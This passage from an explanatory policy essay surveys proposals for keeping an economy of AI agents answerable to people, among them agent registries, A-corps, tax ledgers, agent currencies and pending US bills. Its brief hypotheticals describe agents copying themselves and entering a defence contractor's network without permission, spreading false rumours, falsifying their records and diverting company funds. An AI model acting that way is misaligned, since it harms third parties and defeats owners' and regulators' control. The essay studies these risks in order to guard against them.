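Restrictions like these can fail if they expire. The Dawes Act of 1887 divided much of Native American tribal land into individual plots, which the owners generally couldn't sell for 25 years. Congress later allowed earlier sales. By 1934 Native owners had lost about 27 million acres of these plots, largely through sales and unpaid taxes. A human reservation would also need rules against front men and long leases, or an agent could pay a person to hold the title while it used the land.

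### Whether owners would keep the proceeds

All these measures assume that owners can collect what their property earns. Beren Millidge disputes this in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, partly because managers know far more about a business than its investors do. A shareholder with small stakes in a thousand companies has little reason to study any one of them. Millidge expects the gap to widen when the managers are AI systems that are faster and better informed than the owners. People might then still hold shares but have no practical way to direct the companies or claim their profits.

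An owner can keep the title to an asset and still lose much of its income, as absentee landlords in eighteenth-century Ireland often did. Many let their estates to middlemen on long leases at a fixed rent, and the middlemen sublet the land to farmers, often for much more. If a middleman paid £1,000 a year and collected £2,500, the landlord received only 40% of what the farmers paid.

Many landlords cut out the middlemen as the leases ended. They could find out what the farmers paid and let the land to someone else. Millidge similarly notes that feudal landowners could claim nearly all of a farm's surplus because harvests were fairly predictable. It is much harder to work out what a new kind of AI company ought to earn.

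The history of large companies is more reassuring. Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means argued in 1932 that shareholders in big American companies had become too scattered to control their managers. Yet American shares have returned roughly 7% a year after inflation over the long run. This is strong evidence that shareholders can lose much of their control and still receive the proceeds.

But the arrangements that protected those shareholders might not work on AI managers. A board can dismiss a chief executive, but the replacement would change little if every candidate ran on the same model. Managers must keep investors happy when they need to raise money, but not when the company can pay for its growth out of earnings. Millidge notes that the founders of successful internet companies kept a lot of control because they needed relatively little outside capital.

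The best reply is that owners could have capable and faithful AI systems too, as a commenter on *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* argued about investing. A public fund could use its own systems to audit companies and vote its shares, as long as those systems were about as capable as the managers they checked.

Owners can also use rules that require less understanding of the business. A company's charter could oblige it to pay shareholders 4% of its assets each year, and let them replace its management if it missed a payment. Even a shareholder who couldn't follow the business would notice a missed payment. Managers might understate the assets, so independent auditors and a choice of AI systems from rival developers would still matter.

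The essay *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that replacing workers with AI would entrench those who are already powerful and give society less reason to care about everyone else. Millidge, by contrast, expects new companies to overtake the old owners. People with no capital do badly in both accounts.

Millidge also concedes that living standards would probably rise and that people's political power would outlast their economic power. But another reader of the essay warned that a very powerful AI might stop recognising human property rights, which no ownership scheme would prevent. The same reader expected most people to find the distribution of capital grossly unfair and try to change the system. Broad ownership would give them more reason to defend the system.

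### If agents own the capital themselves

None of these measures restores the tie that comes from work. They provide income that supports household spending, but each depends mainly on one of the other three ties, and some would work better than others if agents owned capital outright.

| Measure | Main tie it holds | If agents own capital outright |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic capital | Ownership | Covers agents' companies only if they must issue shares to the public |
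| Public wealth fund | Ownership, including votes if it uses them | Keeps its own assets, but its share shrinks if agents save more |
| Auctioned permits | Taxation | Agents must also buy permits, as long as states can enforce the cap |
| Windfall promises | Ownership, if the pledge is in shares | Bind only the companies that made them |
| Reserved property rights | Natural resources | Keep working if courts exclude agents and their front men |

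Korinek and Lockwood consider the extreme case in which an AI entity owns all capital and spends part of what it produces on its own goals. People receive only what the government takes from the rest. This resembles harvesting a forest, because taking more now leaves less to grow. In the simplest version of their model, the best tax rate each year is

τ = 1 − β

where β is the weight people give to next year's wellbeing compared with this year's. If β is 0.96, the rate is 4%.

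Suppose the entity starts with 100 units of capital and has 120 a year later, after its own spending. A 4% tax gives people 4.8 units and leaves 115.2, so their income grows by 15.2% a year. A 10% tax gives them 12 units at first, but their income grows by only 8% a year. After about fourteen years, the lower rate gives them more each year. With a different assumption about how willing people are to wait for a richer future, the model gives a rate of about 11%.

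The same reasoning applies to a non-profit AI system that people still control. Korinek and Lockwood conclude that it should spend a constant fraction, 1 − β, on people and reinvest the rest. This fraction is close to Norway's 3% and Sanders's 5%, and far below the 15 points that shrank the fund in the example.

People who own the capital can vote to raise their payout rate in a bad year. If the AI entity owns it, people depend on a government that can still make the entity pay, and the existence of such a government is an assumption built into the model. Korinek and Lockwood suggest that acquiring shares early might slow the arrival of an economy like this, and provide institutions for sharing its income if it comes.

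## Rules for agents' identity, money and markets

A government can tax an AI entity, or make it pay its shareholders, only if it can find out which agent earned the money and who is behind that agent. Some proposals would build that information into the agents. Others would change the money agents use, or the markets they trade in, so that markets keep responding to people. Almost none of these measures are in force.

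### Registering agents

States have given people official identities for thousands of years, partly to tax them. Hadfield and Koh cite the rulers of Qin, in what is now China, who imposed surnames in the fourth century BC to help with taxation, conscription and forced labour. Companies also have to register with a state before they can sue or be sued in its courts, but AI agents have no equivalent form of identity or registration.

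One option is to require every agent that enters into contracts to register a principal, a person or company legally responsible for everything the agent does. A court or tax office could then look up the principal of any such agent.

But courts rarely hold people liable for harm they couldn't foresee or prevent. Suppose a user tells an agent to make $1 million, and it does so by spreading false rumours about a company. The user may say they never authorised this. Principals are usually liable only for acts within their agent's authority, and such a broad instruction doesn't show where that authority ends. Hadfield and Koh think agents may need new liability rules. As an alternative, they discuss letting people sue the agent itself, but it would then need assets a court could seize, which brings back the dangers of letting agents own property.

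A registry could also record how agents have behaved. An agent that once broke a contract by accident might deserve a second chance, but a dishonest one could use the same leniency to start again with a clean record. Agents might also falsify their records. Hadfield and Koh cite a model in which cooperation always breaks down among long-lived traders who can tamper with their records, which is a reason to store agents' records where they can't alter them.

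Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act* (2026) would have the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, keep a register of companies that provide AI agents. People could appoint an agent to shop and manage their accounts on large online platforms, on the same terms as if they did it themselves. Providers would have to link each agent to its human operator's identity, according to CyberScoop. The FTC could remove violators from the register. Platforms could turn unregistered providers away, according to a summary from the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026), but the FTC couldn't make them do so. The bill covers agents that act for consumers, so it would leave out most trade between companies' agents.

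### Companies that people own and AI systems run

Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identity, which connects an agent's action to a human principal, from "thick" identity, which picks out the agent itself so that a penalty affects whatever made the decision. Thick identity matters when no person could have prevented a harm.

In their example, a user asks an assistant to speed up a home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults other companies' models, and together they start using a defence contractor's network without permission. When the FBI arrives, some of the agents no longer exist and nobody can tell which one was responsible.

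Arbel and colleagues propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that identified people own and AI systems run. An A-corp could hold property, make contracts and be sued. An AI manager would hold the A-corp's private key and give other agents tokens with narrower powers. For example, one copy of an AI assistant might be allowed to read the network settings, and another to spend up to $100. A public registry would list the owners and the codes needed to check the tokens. The A-corp would be liable for anything an agent did with a valid token, whichever copy did it.

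They also expect A-corps to sort agents by their goals. If a manager shared its key with agents that had different goals, those agents would soon spend the company's money. A-corps that chose their agents badly would run out of funds. Agents in the surviving A-corps would have something to lose from a fine, unless they could easily move their work to a new A-corp.

An A-corp stays tied to humans through ownership, because its owners can take the profits or close it. But Arbel and colleagues suggest that some owners might pay successful AI managers a kind of salary by letting them use part of the company's assets for the managers' own goals. Humans would still have some control over this money because the owners could stop paying it, but stopping would be harder if the company couldn't function without those managers.

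Companies would have some reason to adopt the system voluntarily, since customers prefer a supplier they can sue. Arbel and colleagues argue that this incentive wouldn't be enough. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never chose to deal with its operator. Two parties to an illegal sale both prefer secrecy, and many honest businesses would rather not pay for checks. Arbel and colleagues therefore want the law to require agents to show credentials, and to allow businesses that fail to check them to share liability for any resulting harm.

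A similar duty already works in finance. Since 2018, investment firms in the European Union have generally had to refuse to trade for a company that lacks a legal entity identifier, a 20-character code in a public register. The firms do most of the enforcement because they risk penalties themselves.

The A-corp's disclosure rule would be stricter than the rules for ordinary US companies. Many states don't make LLCs disclose their owners, and the federal ownership register exempts companies formed in the United States. Agents could therefore avoid the A-corp rules by working through an ordinary LLC, unless the law covered ordinary LLCs too.

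Delaware's proposed artificial intelligence company (AIC) shares some of the A-corp's features. It would have to keep a log of its activity and tell everyone it dealt with that it was a test entity, according to The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* (2026). It couldn't do banking, and officials could suspend it or ask a court to dissolve it. Unlike an A-corp, whose owners must be identifiable people, an AIC could belong to another company.

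### The agent passport and the ledger

Registration shows who is responsible for an agent but not how much tax they owe. Syed, Akarma and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots*, propose a system that would show both. Every agent or robot above a certain size would have a passport, an electronic record of its legal owner, location, type of work, output, and use of energy and computing. The machine would gain no rights from the passport, and its owner would pay the tax.

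A second record, the Factor-Origin Ledger, would divide each job's value added among people, AI, robots, data and ordinary equipment. It could, for example, use the Shapley value, which averages what each contributor adds over every order in which the contributors could have joined.

Suppose a courier working alone would produce $40 of value, a dispatch agent alone would produce nothing, and together they would produce $100. The agent adds $60 if it joins after the courier and nothing if it comes first, so its average contribution is $30. The courier's average contribution is $70.

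The calculation is precise, but it relies on a guess that the courier alone would have produced $40. If the company claimed $60 instead, the agent's contribution would fall to $20, and the tax on it would fall by a third. Syed and colleagues acknowledge that these divisions are approximate and that companies might describe work that replaces people as work that helps them.

### One payment from agent to tax office

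Syed and colleagues illustrate the tax with a delivery company that has replaced 100 human workers with 30 people, 40 dispatch agents and 50 delivery robots. Combining their figures with the A-corp registry shows what could happen when a bakery's agent orders a delivery for $25:

1. The bakery's agent has a token that allows it to spend up to $100 a day on deliveries.
2. The dispatch agent presents its own token. The bakery's agent checks with the registry that the company exists, has a recorded owner and lets this agent sell deliveries. Arbel and colleagues expect such a check to take 100 to 300 milliseconds.
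3. The bakery pays $25. The delivery company has spent $5 on supplies from other businesses, so its value added is $20.
4. The agent's and robot's passports record the job, and the ledger attributes 55% of the $20, or $11, to them.
5. The company deducts $1 for the machines' running costs and pays 12.6% of the remaining $10, which is $1.26.
6. The government spends 50 cents of this on lower payroll taxes for the remaining workers and puts 76 cents in a public wealth fund.

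The company would really file for a whole month. On value added of $1 million, it would pay $63,000. The rate starts at 12%, rises by 5.6 percentage points because the company replaced 70% of its workers, then falls by 3 points for retraining and 2 points for fewer accidents.

A company run by agents from the start would have replaced nobody, so it would pay 12% unless another surcharge applied, slightly less than the company that retrained its staff. The rules also allow depreciation deductions. If these were as generous as US bonus depreciation, a company that kept buying robots could owe nothing. Syed and colleagues report that their scheme did well in simulations, but this is weak evidence because they give no figures for revenue or poverty.

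### Where the chain could break

People who run downloaded models on their own computers might never register them. Unregistered agents could still deal with anyone who didn't check credentials. Barter would remove the $25 payment, for instance if the dispatch agents swapped deliveries for computing time. The passports would help here, because an auditor could ask why robots were using power every day without any sales.

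A false principal is harder to spot, because a front man's name in the registry looks like any other. A tax office could compare records. If a company earned $2 million a year and its registered owner declared $30,000 in income, investigators would have reason to ask where the profit went.

Catching fraud at this speed would require AI. Tomašev and colleagues propose three layers of oversight. Automated systems would flag suspicious trades, a second set could freeze accounts while it gathered evidence, and human experts would decide the hardest cases. If agents made 10 million trades a day, the first layer flagged one in 1,000, and the second passed on one in 100 of those, people would review 100 cases a day. If trade grew a hundredfold, they would face 10,000 a day. A government that didn't hire more reviewers would have to let machines decide most of those cases, which would weaken human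 control even if the rules stayed the same.

All these records threaten **privacy**. Arbel and colleagues compare their registry to card payments, where a shop learns that a card is valid and investigators need legal authority to find out whose it is. Tomašev and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. The bakery's agent could prove that it had $25 without revealing its $100 budget, which a seller might use to raise the price. The ledger would be more intrusive, because it needs detailed logs of how a company works. Syed and colleagues warn that hackers could attack or falsify this data.

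**Small users** would bear a larger burden relative to their spending. If registration and audits cost $500 a year, they would add 0.005% to the costs of a company whose agents spend $10 million, but would double the costs of a freelancer whose agent buys $500 of data. Exempting small users would help them but also encourage large ones to divide their work among many small agents. Arbel and colleagues suggest a lighter version that covers only high-risk fields such as finance, health care and critical infrastructure.

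### A currency for agents

Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents could trade in their own currency, which people and companies could exchange for ordinary money under some human supervision. This would put a barrier between agents' rapid trading and the rest of the economy, but it would also hold back gains.

Suppose agents trade in credits worth $1 each, and the exchange converts at most 10 million credits a day. During a panic, holders try to convert 2 billion credits in an afternoon. The limit keeps almost all of those conversions from reaching the banking system that day, but holders still lose money if the credits fall in value.

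In normal times, the agents earn their owners 50 million credits a day. Only 10 million of these can leave the agent economy, so 40 million stay behind. After a year, the owners have 14.6 billion credits that they can spend only inside the agent economy. They have a legal claim to the surplus but can't use most of it to pay for things like rent.

A temporary pause during a panic would do less damage than a permanent limit. A government could also collect taxes in credits and spend them on agents' services for its citizens, such as medical research, legal advice or tutoring. People would then gain from the agent economy even if little money crossed the barrier, though they would still need ordinary money for food and housing.

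Another danger is that agents will hoard their credits. Tomašev and colleagues note that local currencies work better when people keep spending them. In 1932 the Austrian town of Wörgl issued notes that lost 1% of their value each month unless the holder bought a stamp. The central bank shut the scheme down the following year. A similar charge on agents' credits would discourage hoarding, but agents might respond by buying more computing power and running more copies of themselves, which would not benefit people.

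Financial regulators would have to supervise the exchange and stop unofficial ones. That would be difficult, because agents can already use stablecoins. The barrier could also fail if banks accepted credits as security for ordinary loans, because a crash in the credits would then reach the banks.

### Auctions with equal budgets

A currency could also give everyone the same say in an agent market. Tomašev and colleagues take this idea from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who imagined an auction in which everyone starts with equal money. Dworkin considered the result fair if it passed the "envy test", meaning nobody would prefer another person's purchases to their own.

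Suppose three neighbours, Ana, Ben and Cara, have agents that bid for time on a public computer. The computer has 5 daytime hours and 20 night hours available, and each neighbour gets 100 credits. Ana runs a live translation service, so one daytime hour is worth as much to Ana as four night hours. Ben and Cara can use any hour equally well.

If every hour cost 10 credits, Ana's agent would ask for 10 daytime hours, twice as many as there are. The auctioneer therefore raises the daytime price to 20 credits.

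| Person | Buys | Worth to them, in night hours | Worth of an equal share of all the hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 daytime hours at 20 credits | 20 | 13.3 |
| Ben | 10 night hours at 10 credits | 10 | 8.3 |
| Cara | 10 night hours at 10 credits | 10 | 8.3 |

All three do better than they would under an equal split of the hours, and nobody envies anyone else. Ben and Cara would rather have ten hours than Ana's five, and ten night hours are worth only half as much to Ana as the daytime ones.

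The auction gives people equal budgets but not equally good agents. If Cara's agent needed twice as long as Ben's for the same work, Cara would get half as much done, and the result would still pass the envy test. People who have no agent or don't want one would need another way to take part.

Fake identities would do more damage. If Ben registered a fake person and collected a second 100 credits, the price of a night hour would rise to 15 credits. Ben would get 13.3 hours, and Cara would get 6.7 hours instead of 10. Whoever ran the auction would therefore need proof that each account belonged to a different person. Some systems rely on verified users to vouch for one another, and others use iris scans, which many people would refuse.

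An agent with no person behind it would receive no credits, so people's wants would set demand for what is in the pool, however rich such agents were elsewhere. But the credits buy nothing outside the pool, and a company that can rent out its computers for dollars has little reason to accept them. A government would therefore have to buy or build most of what the pool offered, and stop people from selling their credits to agents for cash.

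### Markets with a public goal

In what Tomašev and colleagues call a "mission economy", agents earn money by helping to achieve a public goal. They suggest trying this on a university's energy grid, a city's delivery vehicles or a farming district's water supply. The reward would pass along the chain of agents that contributed. For example, an agent that found a leaking pipe would share its payment with the agent that supplied the map.

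The goal has to capture what people care about. Suppose a district pays agents $2 for every 1,000 litres of water they save. The agents might repair pipes, or they might persuade farmers to leave fields unplanted. If leaving fields unplanted cost the district $5 of wheat for every 1,000 litres saved, the district would be paying agents to make it poorer. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this risk and cite critics of earlier mission-based policies, who say that officials oversimplify problems, favour particular companies and pursue one goal at the expense of another.

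Missions would let voters set part of final demand directly, but only as much as the public could pay for. If tax revenue stopped keeping pace with agents' output, missions would become a small part of the agent economy.

### Agents that represent people faithfully

All these markets depend on agents doing what their principals want. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding research on this through Scaling Trust, a programme with a budget of nearly £50 million. Obadia (2026) describes the programme's aim as a world in which agents are people's "faithful representatives". Each agent would hold its user's private information, keep adjusting to what the user wants, and negotiate with other agents for them.

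ARIA's *Scaling Trust call for proposals* (2026) offered grants of between £100,000 and £3 million for tools and basic research. ARIA is also building an Arena, a physical site where agents will run organisations in a small economy, pay one another, operate machines and sell real products. Teams will compete for prizes worth several million pounds in total. ARIA once planned to open the Arena in the third quarter of 2026, but *Scaling Trust* now gives the opening date as early 2027.

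Competitors will test one another's security, which matters because Tomašev and colleagues expect criminals to build "agent traps", such as websites that trick agents into spending money or revealing secrets. The Arena could also provide evidence on decoupling if its organisers recorded who could claim the profits.

Warner's bill would instead impose a legal duty on consumer agents to act in their users' best interest. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, expects this to strain business models that depend on advertising and to push providers towards subscriptions and other charges. It also expects sellers to try to influence the agents instead of their users. Subscriptions would remove one conflict of interest, but people with less money might end up with weaker agents.

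### What is law and what is only a proposal

Congress had not passed a federal AI law by mid-October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Senator Mark Warner released the AI AGENT Act as a discussion draft in June, and his office said in July that he was introducing it.

Two other bills cover parts of the same problem, though neither provides for tracing an agent's income. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have a federal agency write standards for finding, verifying, monitoring and cutting off agents on an organisation's network, according to IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI*. One of its sponsors compared this to giving every agent a driver's license. The AI Agent Accountability Act would make operators and developers liable for some hacking by their agents, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to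 Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*.

Delaware has gone slightly further than Congress. In July 2025 it adopted a resolution directing officials to design a supervised trial for agents, according to *Legislative Advisory 20* from the Office of the Governor of Delaware. The bill that would create AICs needs votes from three-fifths of all members in each house.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Who would enforce it |
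|---|---|---|
| Companies that software governs | Law in a few states, including Wyoming and Tennessee | State courts and registries |
| US register of consumer agents | Bill | FTC |
| Delaware's AIC | Draft bill for a 30-month trial | A state committee and the courts |
| A-corps | Academic proposal | A public registry, and businesses that check credentials |
| Agent passport and ledger | Academic proposal | Tax authorities |
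| Agent currency | Academic proposal | Financial regulators |
| Equal-budget auctions and mission economies | Academic proposal | Whoever runs the market |
| ARIA's Arena | Funded pilot, not yet open | ARIA |

### Enforcement across borders

Because states compete to register companies, agents that wanted secrecy could choose whichever state didn't require their owners' names.

Arbel and colleagues suggest that countries recognise foreign A-corps that meet minimum standards, much as they already recognise foreign companies. They admit that countries would be slow to agree, but think rules in a few large economies would push others to follow.

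Syed and colleagues propose dividing a company's tax base among countries according to where its usage, revenue, users and physical operations are. Suppose a country has 50% of a company's usage, 40% of its revenue, 60% of its users and 10% of its physical operations. If the four factors count equally, the country can tax their average, 40% of the base, wherever the company has its headquarters.

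This requires countries to agree on the weights. If that country counted only users and the country with the other 90% of the machines counted only machines, they would tax 150% of the base between them. A fully decoupled economy would have no human users to count, so the formula would have to rely mostly on where the machines were.

Many shipowners register their ships in countries such as Panama and Liberia, partly to avoid stricter rules at home. In 1982, European maritime authorities agreed to inspect foreign ships that called at their ports and to detain dangerous ones, wherever they were registered. A country could partly address the same problem with foreign agents by forbidding its banks, cloud companies and online platforms to deal with any that lacked an identified owner.

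That would work as long as agents needed something from the countries that enforced the rule. A large economy could put a lot of pressure on agents that sold to its citizens or rented its computers. It would have much less power over agents in a permissive state if they had their own chips and electricity and traded only with one another.
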